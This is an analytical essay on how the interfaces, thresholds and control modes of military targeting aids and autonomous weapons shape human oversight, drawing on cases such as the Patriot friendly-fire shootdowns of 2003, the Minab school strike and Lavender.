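- **For "F-14":** one reply with a military code, take-off from an airfield that fighters used, and no answer to warnings.
- **Against:** a steady climb, a civilian code, a position inside an air corridor, and no radar signals typical of a fighter.
- **Unknown:** whether the pilot had heard the warnings.

Such a list makes it harder to overlook a fact that does not fit. But it can mislead an operator who counts the entries without weighing them, since several weak signs may matter less than one strong sign. Designers also have to choose what to treat as evidence. The demonstrator's panel for the 83% vehicle marks a radar and a cannon, which support the identification, but has no field for evidence against it.

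Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of their prototype with eight expert Navy teams. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping scenarios involving many ambiguous aircraft and ships, using only its usual displays in two and adding the prototype in the other two. With the prototype, the teams exchanged significantly fewer messages clarifying the situation, identified significantly more critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

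This is fairly good evidence that better displays help experienced crews, because the researchers compared each team with itself and varied the order of the scenarios. But they tested only eight teams and could not measure the effect of each panel separately. Taking more defensive action against real threats is also not the same result as attacking fewer airliners.

### Ranking

The Navy prototype had a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen for the most important tracks, with the highest priority on the left. The buttons moved when the situation changed. The designers meant this to draw a commander's attention to new dangers and keep the commander from fixating on a single aircraft.

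A ranking also draws attention away from whatever is at the bottom of the list or missing from it. If the list is ordered by danger to the ship, an airliner will move up when it looks like an attacker, but not because the ship's own missiles endanger its passengers.

The sorting rule can determine which of the demonstrator's four vehicles an operator examines. If the designers sort by score, an operator with time for only two will examine those at 83% and 70%. This order helps the operator find targets quickly. If they sort by doubt, the operator will start with the least certain cases, the vehicles at 62% and 65%, where a careful look may be more likely to change the decision. People who weigh missed targets and wrongful attacks differently could reasonably prefer different orders.

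### The age of the data

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Military staff had used the decision-support system Maven to prepare the target list, and commanders approved the strikes. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and accounts from officials and the software's maker leave the cause in dispute.

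*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) draws on accounts from officials involved in the investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show it separated from the base by 2017 and with brightly painted walls and play markings by 2018. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as military, and staff loaded the record into Maven with other potential targets.

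The officials said that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

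If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance. An empty warning field can mean that the software checked a record and found nothing wrong, or that it never checked. A display should show which is the case, for example with "no conflict found" or "not checked".

A CNN report from July gives a different account. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some records were out of date, but commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified.

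Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a database but not where Maven's users were looking. A better display might have helped if the users never saw a warning, but a larger warning would probably have changed little if commanders saw the original and went ahead. A system that blocked an old target until someone had verified it again might have worked better, although commanders trying to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours might not have accepted the delay.

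Showing one date might not solve the problem either. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed signs of a school, so the age of the images officials used may not fully explain the mistake.

A target record has at least three relevant dates: when a satellite took the picture, when someone last edited the record, and when someone last verified what the site was used for. A single "last updated" field could show last week's date because a clerk corrected a spelling, even if nobody had verified the site's use for ten years. The Navy prototype showed how old an alert was instead of the time it occurred, because commanders wanted to know its age. A target record could be similarly direct by showing "Site use last verified nine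 years ago."

How old target data can be and still be usable depends on the target. A truck's position may be useless after ten minutes. A bridge will stay where it is for decades, but its military use may change much sooner. With an autonomous weapon system, people might not check the date of the data before an attack, so someone has to set an age limit in advance and decide whether the weapon must hold fire once the data exceed it.

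### Civilian presence

The Navy prototype's map had an optional population density overlay for commanders to use when they needed it. Making the overlay optional kept the map clear for tracking ships and aircraft, but it also meant a commander had to think of civilians before the display would show where they lived.

Population density describes how many people usually live in an area, not how many are there now. A school may have no residents but be full of children on a weekday morning. A blank patch on the map might mean that the area is empty or that nobody has collected data about it.

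The demonstrator's scenario mixes military vehicles with civilian infrastructure, but the panel for the 83% vehicle has no field for civilians nearby. An operator can look for them in the video, though the marked parts and enlarged picture draw attention to the vehicle. Adding an estimate of the number of civilians nearby would make civilian harm harder to forget. But an estimate of zero could be worse than none if the sensor cannot detect people inside buildings. In that case, the panel would need to show "none detected outdoors" or "not assessed".

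Someone also has to produce the estimate. The Pentagon had specialist teams that mapped the civilian environment around potential targets, but before the Iran war it cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions. If a civilian overlay on Maven's screen had relied on the same outdated record as the target list, it would have had the same weakness.

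Whether to show civilian data by default is a political choice. Leaving it off puts more risk on civilians whom a busy operator forgets, but showing it may put the operator's own side at more risk if the extra information slows the response to an attacker.

### "I do not know"

When software cannot identify an object with confidence, labeling it "unknown" is honest and makes it easier for operators to notice that they need more information. But the label alone does not help them decide how to get it. The sensor may have had a poor view, two sensors may have given conflicting readings, or the object may be unlike anything in the training data. A second pass by the drone could help if the view was poor, but if the object is unlike the training data, it might only produce more pictures that the software cannot interpret.

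The April 2021 mock-up of the demonstrator had about thirty question marks across the screen, apparently for objects that the software had not identified. They give an operator a fair idea of how much remains unknown, but nobody could investigate thirty objects before the enemy shot down the drone. Designers could hide most of the question marks or rank them, but the operator would then be less aware of what the software had failed to identify.

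Designers could use broader labels. A label like "fast-moving vehicle" or "group of people" is less useful for choosing a target than "SA-22" or "fighters", but it is more likely to be true. An operator who wants a specific identification has to look for more evidence.

Koch argues that military systems need a form of "artificial self-criticism", because algorithms can report objects that do not exist and miss ones that do. Software can detect some of these failures, for instance when two sensors give conflicting readings. But some objects leave no trace in the data, so software cannot mark every blind spot, and a clear area on the screen does not prove that the ground is empty.

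Labelling a contact "unknown" gives little protection if the rule attached to that label is dangerous, as "unidentified assumed hostile" was on the *Vincennes*. Designers of an autonomous weapon system have to decide what it does when a contact is unknown, such as hold fire, ask a person or continue to search.

### The moral buffer

A display may affect how responsible people feel as well as what they notice. Cummings argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves psychologically from the harm they cause. An operator sees a symbol instead of a person, and a recommendation from the computer can make it seem that the computer is in charge. Cummings suggests that people treat the computer like another member of the group, and can shift some of their responsibility onto it.

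Part of the evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. According to Cummings, 70% refused to continue when they could see the other person, compared with 35% when they could not. This supports the idea that distance makes it easier to harm someone. It is weaker evidence about displays, because the volunteers were following an experimenter's orders, not trying to identify a military target on a screen.

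More realistic pictures might weaken the buffer, but they would not necessarily improve decisions. A clear video could make an operator more aware of the people in a vehicle without showing whether they were civilians. Cummings is more convincing about signs that seem authoritative. A green tick beside "RoE" can lead an operator to feel that someone else has settled the legal question.

Cummings also describes a flight-simulation experiment that suggests a partial remedy. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors with automated aids and performed better overall. A targeting display could similarly prompt operators for a reason before they press "Confirm". In the demonstrator's scenario, writing that reason would take some of the time left before the enemy shoots down the drone, so designers would have to decide how much time a justification is worth.

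## How operators approve, stop or override an attack

Under management by consent, the system attacks only after the operator approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, whereas under management by exception it attacks unless the operator stops it, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

The difference matters most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose software marks twelve approaching objects as hostile drones, all due to arrive within three minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. The operator can check only six. Under consent, the weapon does not fire at the other six, so any that are hostile drones get through. Under exception, it fires at all six, and if one is a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. The operator checks six objects either way, so whoever chose the mode decided whether the people threatened by the drones or the crew of a misidentified aircraft would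 bear the risk from the other six.

### Five levels of control

Consent and exception are two steps on a longer scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
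3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override it or abort the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Systems at levels 2 and 3 are decision-support systems, and those at levels 4 and 5 are autonomous weapon systems. Operators have to do more at level 2 than at level 3, because they must choose between targets rather than simply agree.

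Amoroso and Tamburrini want levels 1 and 2 to be the default. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules that set the level of control based on the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a target that people had already chosen, since the operator would only need to confirm that nothing important had changed. Level 4 might be acceptable for systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome, that defend occupied sites or vehicles from incoming shells and missiles. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, would be reasons for more control.

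Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 altogether. The Dutch government had argued that commanders can exercise control when they plan an attack, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think this works only for targets whose existence and location are known in advance. If a weapon searches an area for hours, civilians may enter the area after launch, and by then nobody can call the weapon back.

Patriot shows why the "if" part of a rule needs detail. It defends sites against missiles, so a rule that mentioned only the mission would allow level 4. But in 2003 it operated in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini include the presence of friendly forces among the conditions a rule should cover, so a carefully written exception could have permitted automatic fire only where no friendly aircraft were flying.

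### Settings inside each mode

Two weapons at the same level can give their operators very different amounts of control, depending on how designers and commanders set them up.

| Setting | Under consent | Under exception |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | If it is too short, the target escapes or the operator approves without checking | If it is too short, the weapon attacks before the operator has checked |
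| No answer | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires |
| Lost communications | Nobody can approve an attack | Nobody can veto an attack |
| More weapons per operator | Requests pile up, or the operator approves them faster | The operator checks a smaller share of attacks |
| A second approval or a written reason | Makes attacking slower | Makes stopping slower, if the designers require it for a veto |
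| Last point for aborting | Lets the operator withdraw an approval | Lets the operator stop an attack after missing the chance to veto it |

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO argue that designers set operators an impossible task when they give them a moral decision without enough time or information to make it, and that operators in this position are not really in control.

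An operator's silence may mean that they agree with the software, are undecided, or are looking at another screen. A system could hold fire unless operators periodically confirm that they are present. That would protect people from attacks nobody is watching, but it would leave a base undefended if the operator had been wounded.

Designers face a similar choice about what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator. Van Diggelen and colleagues list unreliable links as one reason armed forces want autonomy, since an enemy can jam the signal between operator and weapon. If the weapon holds fire whenever it loses the link, an enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it carries on alone, jamming turns it from a level 3 weapon into a level 5 one. Designers could let it complete an attack that a person has already approved but not choose a new target. A guided torpedo works in roughly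 this way, because people choose its target before launch.

A second approval is useful only if the second person might notice something the first did not. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all wrong identifications. If their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the wrong identifications will get past both reviewers, but if they look at the same misleading track on the same display, nearly half may.

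Seemingly separate sources can also be wrong together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

The option to abort does little good if the people who could order it do not understand what is happening. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy Super Hornet that the crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.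 TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that they also cited a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of its strike group.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

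Some accounts say the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, but the British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to engage and that they launched the missile themselves. That sounds more like consent than exception, although the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as largely automatic. According to an Australian Army article, The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, the whole sequence from misclassification to impact took three minutes.

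The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short compulsory delay might therefore have saved the aircraft even if the crew had not spotted the mistake. But if the target had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the battery's crew.

Patriot's software counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew therefore had no reason to think that their aircraft was failing to identify itself as friendly. The battery might still have identified them by a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using, but nobody had loaded the codes.

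The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have contributed to the missing codes. Without the equipment, the crew also could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The rules still let the battery fire in self-defence, although it could do less to check a target than a connected battery could.

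Senior British officers recommended that every failure of an aircraft's identification system trigger a cockpit warning. They also recommended that a controller check after take-off that each aircraft is replying.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, an order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" caused batteries in automatic mode to fire at a false track. The missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that both batteries had reported a missile to the command centre before it gave the order.

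Two matching reports probably made the command centre more confident. But they were poor evidence if both came from the kind of radar interference that Hawley describes, since two sensors can have the same fault.

The check that commanders added after the Tornado accident failed because the person carrying it out did not realise it was the last step before firing. The word "ready" suggests preparation. A control labelled "allow automatic fire", with the batteries' current mode shown beside it, would have made the consequence much harder to miss.

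After the second shootdown, the Air Force went much further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The restriction did no harm in the end, but only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the outcome does not show that the rule was safe.

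### Display, classification, training and doctrine

The two accidents had several causes, and a better override button would have addressed few of them.

| Cause | What investigators and specialists found | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them | Criteria based on the missiles that Iraq had |
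| Display | Displays and software were a poor match for the conditions of the war | Clearer modes and more ways to question an identification |
| Training | Crews practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms | Exercises with errors that crews do not expect |
| Doctrine | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Rules that require a further check when time allows |

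The evidence on classification is the strongest. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria should have been much tighter. Tighter criteria might have prevented the wrong classification, while a different display might have led the crew to doubt it.

The case against the display is weaker. The Defense Science Board named displays among Patriot's shortcomings, and the slides from MIT OpenCourseWare criticise clutter and a lack of immediate feedback on the older console. But the British inquiry did not list the display as a contributing factor in the Tornado's loss. The screen accurately showed the software's incorrect output.

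Training and doctrine are hard to separate, because crews practised what doctrine required. Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and concluded that it had followed existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

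Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces these problems to what human factors researchers call "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and crew training did not cover it.

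One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly would have been flying there, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded it, units had guidance not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed the mode to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its apparent success made the Army too confident in it.

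Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on whether one counts flights or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and American units mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights, though many of those flights may never have come near a battery. A crew could therefore watch the software handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and reasonably come to trust it. But American units made only 11 engagements, so when the software did identify a target, the chance of a mistake was 18%.

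The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley agrees that people should make the firing decisions, but doubts that they can reliably supervise a complex automated system. An operator may wait for hours with nothing unusual to see, then have about a minute to work out what is happening. Hawley recommends giving crews much more experience with difficult cases and teaching them when not to trust the system. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

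### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that automation bias can kill. To measure how common it is, researchers need experiments in which they control the advice people receive.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to follow it. In the version published in 2024, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. Participants had help from a human or an AI aid, which the researchers described as highly competent or less so.

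People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be also affected the results. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a new system could be worse than none, because it might make cautious soldiers overconfident. However, the study compared people with different levels of experience and did not follow anyone through training.

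*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark, and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed it in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

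This shows that people will give up a fairly good judgment for worthless advice, even when they imagine that lives depend on it. It is poor evidence of how often an operator would make a fatal mistake with a real weapon. Participants had to rely on a fleeting memory and could not look at the evidence again, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. A real targeting aid should also be right much more often than a coin toss, which makes following it more sensible.

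Neither experiment used trained weapon crews, and a sample that represents a country's adults does not represent its armed forces. Soldiers have practice, colleagues and legal duties that should make them more careful, but they also work under orders, fatigue and fear, which may make them less careful. The results help identify what can go wrong, but the percentages cannot be assumed to apply to a military unit.

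*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes from one of its case studies that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Patriot's crews were also fully trained by the standards of the time.

Participants in both experiments also expected to make a decision, so the results reveal more about trust than about vigilance. To study vigilance in air defence, researchers would need real crews to work full shifts with software that was nearly always right, then introduce a rare mistake. They could compare consent with exception and vary the time limit. Such a study would be slow and expensive, because each long shift would produce only one or two useful results.

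### Approving targets in bulk

Having to make many decisions can weaken an operator's consent, even when each decision seems manageable. The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

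The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements.

If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was at level 3 on paper, because a person approved each target, but a 20-second check of someone's sex could not detect most mistakes. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, and nearly all of them could have been men, whom the check would not catch. If the army's account is accurate, people made the real identification elsewhere, with more evidence. An approval step is consistent with both accounts, but records of how long analysts spent on each case, what they looked at and how many they rejected would help to settle which is right.

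Ukraine has a similar problem of scale. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian decision-support system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. The essay warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they cannot properly assess, but it does not report how often they reject one.

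Twelve thousand identifications a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one analyst but not necessarily for an army. At two minutes each, checking them would take 400 hours, or ten people working 40-hour weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people. Whether the identifications are properly checked therefore depends on how many analysts the army assigns, and finding enough is difficult for a country whose front-line units are at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. An army that cannot spare the analysts could limit recommendations to the number its staff can check, but it would then have to leave some real targets alone.

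Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The essay argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more military and civilian deaths, because people cannot respond in fractions of a second.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring an operator to pause, get a second approval or give a reason can prevent a wrongful attack, but the delay can also let a real attacker through. The ratio used to set thresholds, which is how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed threat, can help weigh these effects. The delay is worthwhile if the number of wrongful attacks it prevents, multiplied by this ratio, exceeds the number of threats it lets through.

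Suppose software proposes 100 engagements, of which 90 are real threats and 10 are mistakes, and a 30-second check catches half of the mistakes. On a quiet day, the delay lets two threats through. If a missed threat counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful attack as four, the check prevents 5 × 4 = 20 units and causes 2. In a mass attack, the same delay might let 30 threats through, so the check would do more harm than good. It would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful attack were more than six times as bad as a missed threat.

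These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single rule for all situations will work badly. The danger of acting too late is a strong argument for automatic fire where many threats arrive at once and little else is in the air, but a weak one where most of what the sensor detects is friendly or civilian.

The specialists who worry most about automation often accept it where the case for it is strongest. Hawley thinks that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, and warns that operators who trust the system too little may interfere with it. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but opposes them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that software can compute probabilities about this but cannot judge it. Ramos thinks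 AI might have helped in 2009 by pointing out contradictions between the platoon's sources, as long as a person still made the decision.

Even there, a person's presence does not guarantee the right decision, as Ramos's own mistake shows. Santoro argues for deciding in advance partly because of such failures. A late override helps only if the operator has new information and time to use it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest combining what they call prior control with real-time control. People settle as many of the moral questions as they can before an operation, when they have time to think. Operators then adjust the plan during the operation in response to what they find. For an air defence battery, commanders might permit automatic fire only at objects on a ballistic path and require consent for anything that could be an aircraft. This rule would have helped the Tornado only if the software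 had put anti-radiation missiles, which can resemble descending aircraft, in the second group. It would not have prevented the false ballistic track that led to the F/A-18's loss.

Operators also need help when the system has to act faster than they can. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that a defensive system could colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles, so that a supervisor can quickly see which identifications are doubtful. The supervisor could not check each interception, but might notice many doubtful identifications and switch the system to a mode that requires human consent before it intercepts.

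Most of these options must exist before a crisis. As ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an armed force has fielded a system. A commander can choose between the modes a console offers but cannot add a new one, such as a mode that requires consent only for attacks on aircraft.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the idea of "meaningful human control" is becoming a poor fit because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. They expect a person's role to change from controlling to commanding as each person becomes responsible for more robots with more freedom to act.

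Their model is mission command, which many Western armed forces say they practise. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the intended result, the constraints and the acceptable level of risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve the result, and may change the plan when circumstances change. With a group of armed drones, a commander would set the purpose and limits and then monitor progress, whereas under management by consent an operator would approve each target.

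This describes some future operations more accurately than a consent button that nobody has time to use. It also places responsibility high in the chain of command. Under the Australian military doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability.

But mission command depends on human subordinates who understand why an order was given, notice when it no longer makes sense, and can refuse to carry out an unlawful one. The Australian doctrine bases trust on competence at the assigned task, yet Patriot's crews trusted a system that had already misclassified aircraft in tests. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles.

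The idea of control they are replacing may also be narrower than the one many of its supporters hold. Van Diggelen and colleagues, for example, already count planning and briefing as "control", along with last-minute intervention. If "command" would no longer require someone to be able to intervene, it comes close to level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject because nobody could respond to civilians who arrived after the order.

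Changing the word would not remove the settings either. An order to "protect the base from missiles" does not specify what a weapon should do about a descending aircraft that fails to answer an identification query when the link to headquarters is down and the operator has not responded. A human subordinate might work out what the commander would want, but someone has to decide in advance whether a machine fires in that situation.

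## Who has authority over the choices and who has a claim to be heard

In an imaginary case from the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, a drone asks its operator for permission to strike a vehicle. The operator is still deliberating three seconds before the best moment to strike passes. Two seconds later, the drone attacks without an answer and kills six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control. But someone else must have configured the drone to attack without an answer, and a planner chose to use it in that operation.

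### Who decides what

Trabucco's three-part series in *International Law Studies* examines who makes which decisions about autonomous weapons during development, deployment and engagement. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco's summary of the series for Just Security, describes the roles of three groups. Developers choose the machine-learning technique, the training data and how the interface presents information. Commanders choose whether to deploy a system, where, for how long and against which kinds of target. Operators guide the system, observe it and terminate engagements. Trabucco concludes that operators may in some ways have the least control, although public debate tends to treat them as the ultimate safeguard.

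McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention* similarly distinguishes operating a weapon, such as aiming it and pulling a trigger, from the broader ways a state controls force, such as training, weapon reviews and rules of engagement. Many people contribute to this broader control, and the table adds them to Trabucco's three groups.

| Decider | What they usually decide | What they may not know |
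|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Budgets, general duties and prohibitions | The thresholds and defaults in a particular system |
| Ministers and senior officials | Policy, major purchases and terms for suppliers | How a contractor turned a policy phrase into a number |
| Procurement officials | The requirements a system must meet | Where a unit will use it ten years later |
| Contractors | Training data, classes, thresholds and displays | How crews work under fire |
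| Integrators | Which sensors and databases to connect, and how | Why the developers made their choices |
| Testers | Which conditions to test and how to count failures | How the system behaves in conditions they did not test |
| Legal advisers | Whether a use would be lawful, and under what limits | Technical choices that developers made before consulting them |
| Commanders | Area, duration, target types and operating mode | How the system will respond to a changing enemy |
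| Operators | Approvals, adjustments and aborts | Most earlier choices that the display does not reveal |

Legal advisers can do more if they join the project early. Trabucco warns that without them, developers' technical choices in effect decide whether a weapon can comply with the law. An adviser who first sees a finished weapon can still reject it or recommend limits on its use, but by then changing the sensor or collecting new training data may take years.

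Testers need money and independence. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office by two-thirds.

Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that design features often represent value-laden choices by the people who programmed them. This is true when a programmer sets a default that nobody else considered. In other cases, the programmer implements a requirement that an official wrote, perhaps without foreseeing how it would affect people near a target.

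### Integrators

Integrators fit a new system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) places them between developers, who often know little about military work, and users, who often know little about software. The paper concerns systems that help governments decide whether to go to war, not weapon consoles. It relies on theory and historical examples, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are.

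A component can work as designed and still fail because of how people use it, as Japanese naval codes did in 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway, so they broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese reported that AF was low on water, which confirmed the target of their planned attack. Müller and colleagues argue that better training in how to use the codes, including changing the codewords, would have helped. A component can also fail because nobody connected it to another system, which may have contributed to both the Minab school strike and the loss of the Tornado.

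An integrator can make value choices that look like routine data conversion. For example, a new radar may label aircraft friendly, unknown or hostile, while an older console accepts only "friendly" and "hostile". The integrator then has to convert "unknown" into one of the two. Choosing "hostile" puts airliners at greater risk and choosing "friendly" puts the unit at greater risk, but the integrator may have been told only to make the formats compatible.

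Müller and colleagues observe that few people notice integrators who do their job well, and that after a failure people tend to blame the design or the user. Integrators may also be temporary contractors whom senior users can overrule or dismiss, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about risks. But they have some bargaining power, because the organisation cannot put the system into use without them.

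Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, organised discussions with users, and contract terms that reflect how much safety depends on the integrator's role. These measures would make it easier for an integrator to ask what "unknown" should become. They would not give the integrator authority to choose which group bears the risk, so the integrator also needs an official who is responsible for answering that question.

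### How a value choice becomes a specification

A value choice can go unrecognised throughout a procurement. In an invented example, a ministry asks for a decision-support system that finds enemy vehicles "reliably" without overloading its operator. A procurement official turns this into two requirements: the system must recognise at least 95% of enemy vehicles and produce no more than ten false alerts an hour. The contractor finds that the software reaches 95% only at a threshold of 0.60 or lower, so it uses 0.60. Testers confirm that the system meets both requirements, and the ministry buys it.

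If the scores are true probabilities, setting the threshold at 0.60 implies that a false identification is only 1.5 times as bad as a missed target (0.60 / 0.40). No official has seen or approved that ratio, even though everyone involved has done their job.

The limit on false alerts is another value choice, because it protects the operator's attention more than the people in the vehicles. Under a limit of ten false alerts an hour, the system could misidentify 1% of civilian vehicles on a road that carries 1,000 of them an hour, but 20% on a road that carries 50.

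Ministers cannot examine every line of a contract, and they can legitimately delegate decisions to officials and engineers. But they need to understand what they are delegating. The requirement "maximum ten false alerts an hour" sounds like a matter for engineers, but a minister can accept or reject one of its consequences, which is that on quiet roads the system may wrongly mark one civilian vehicle in five.

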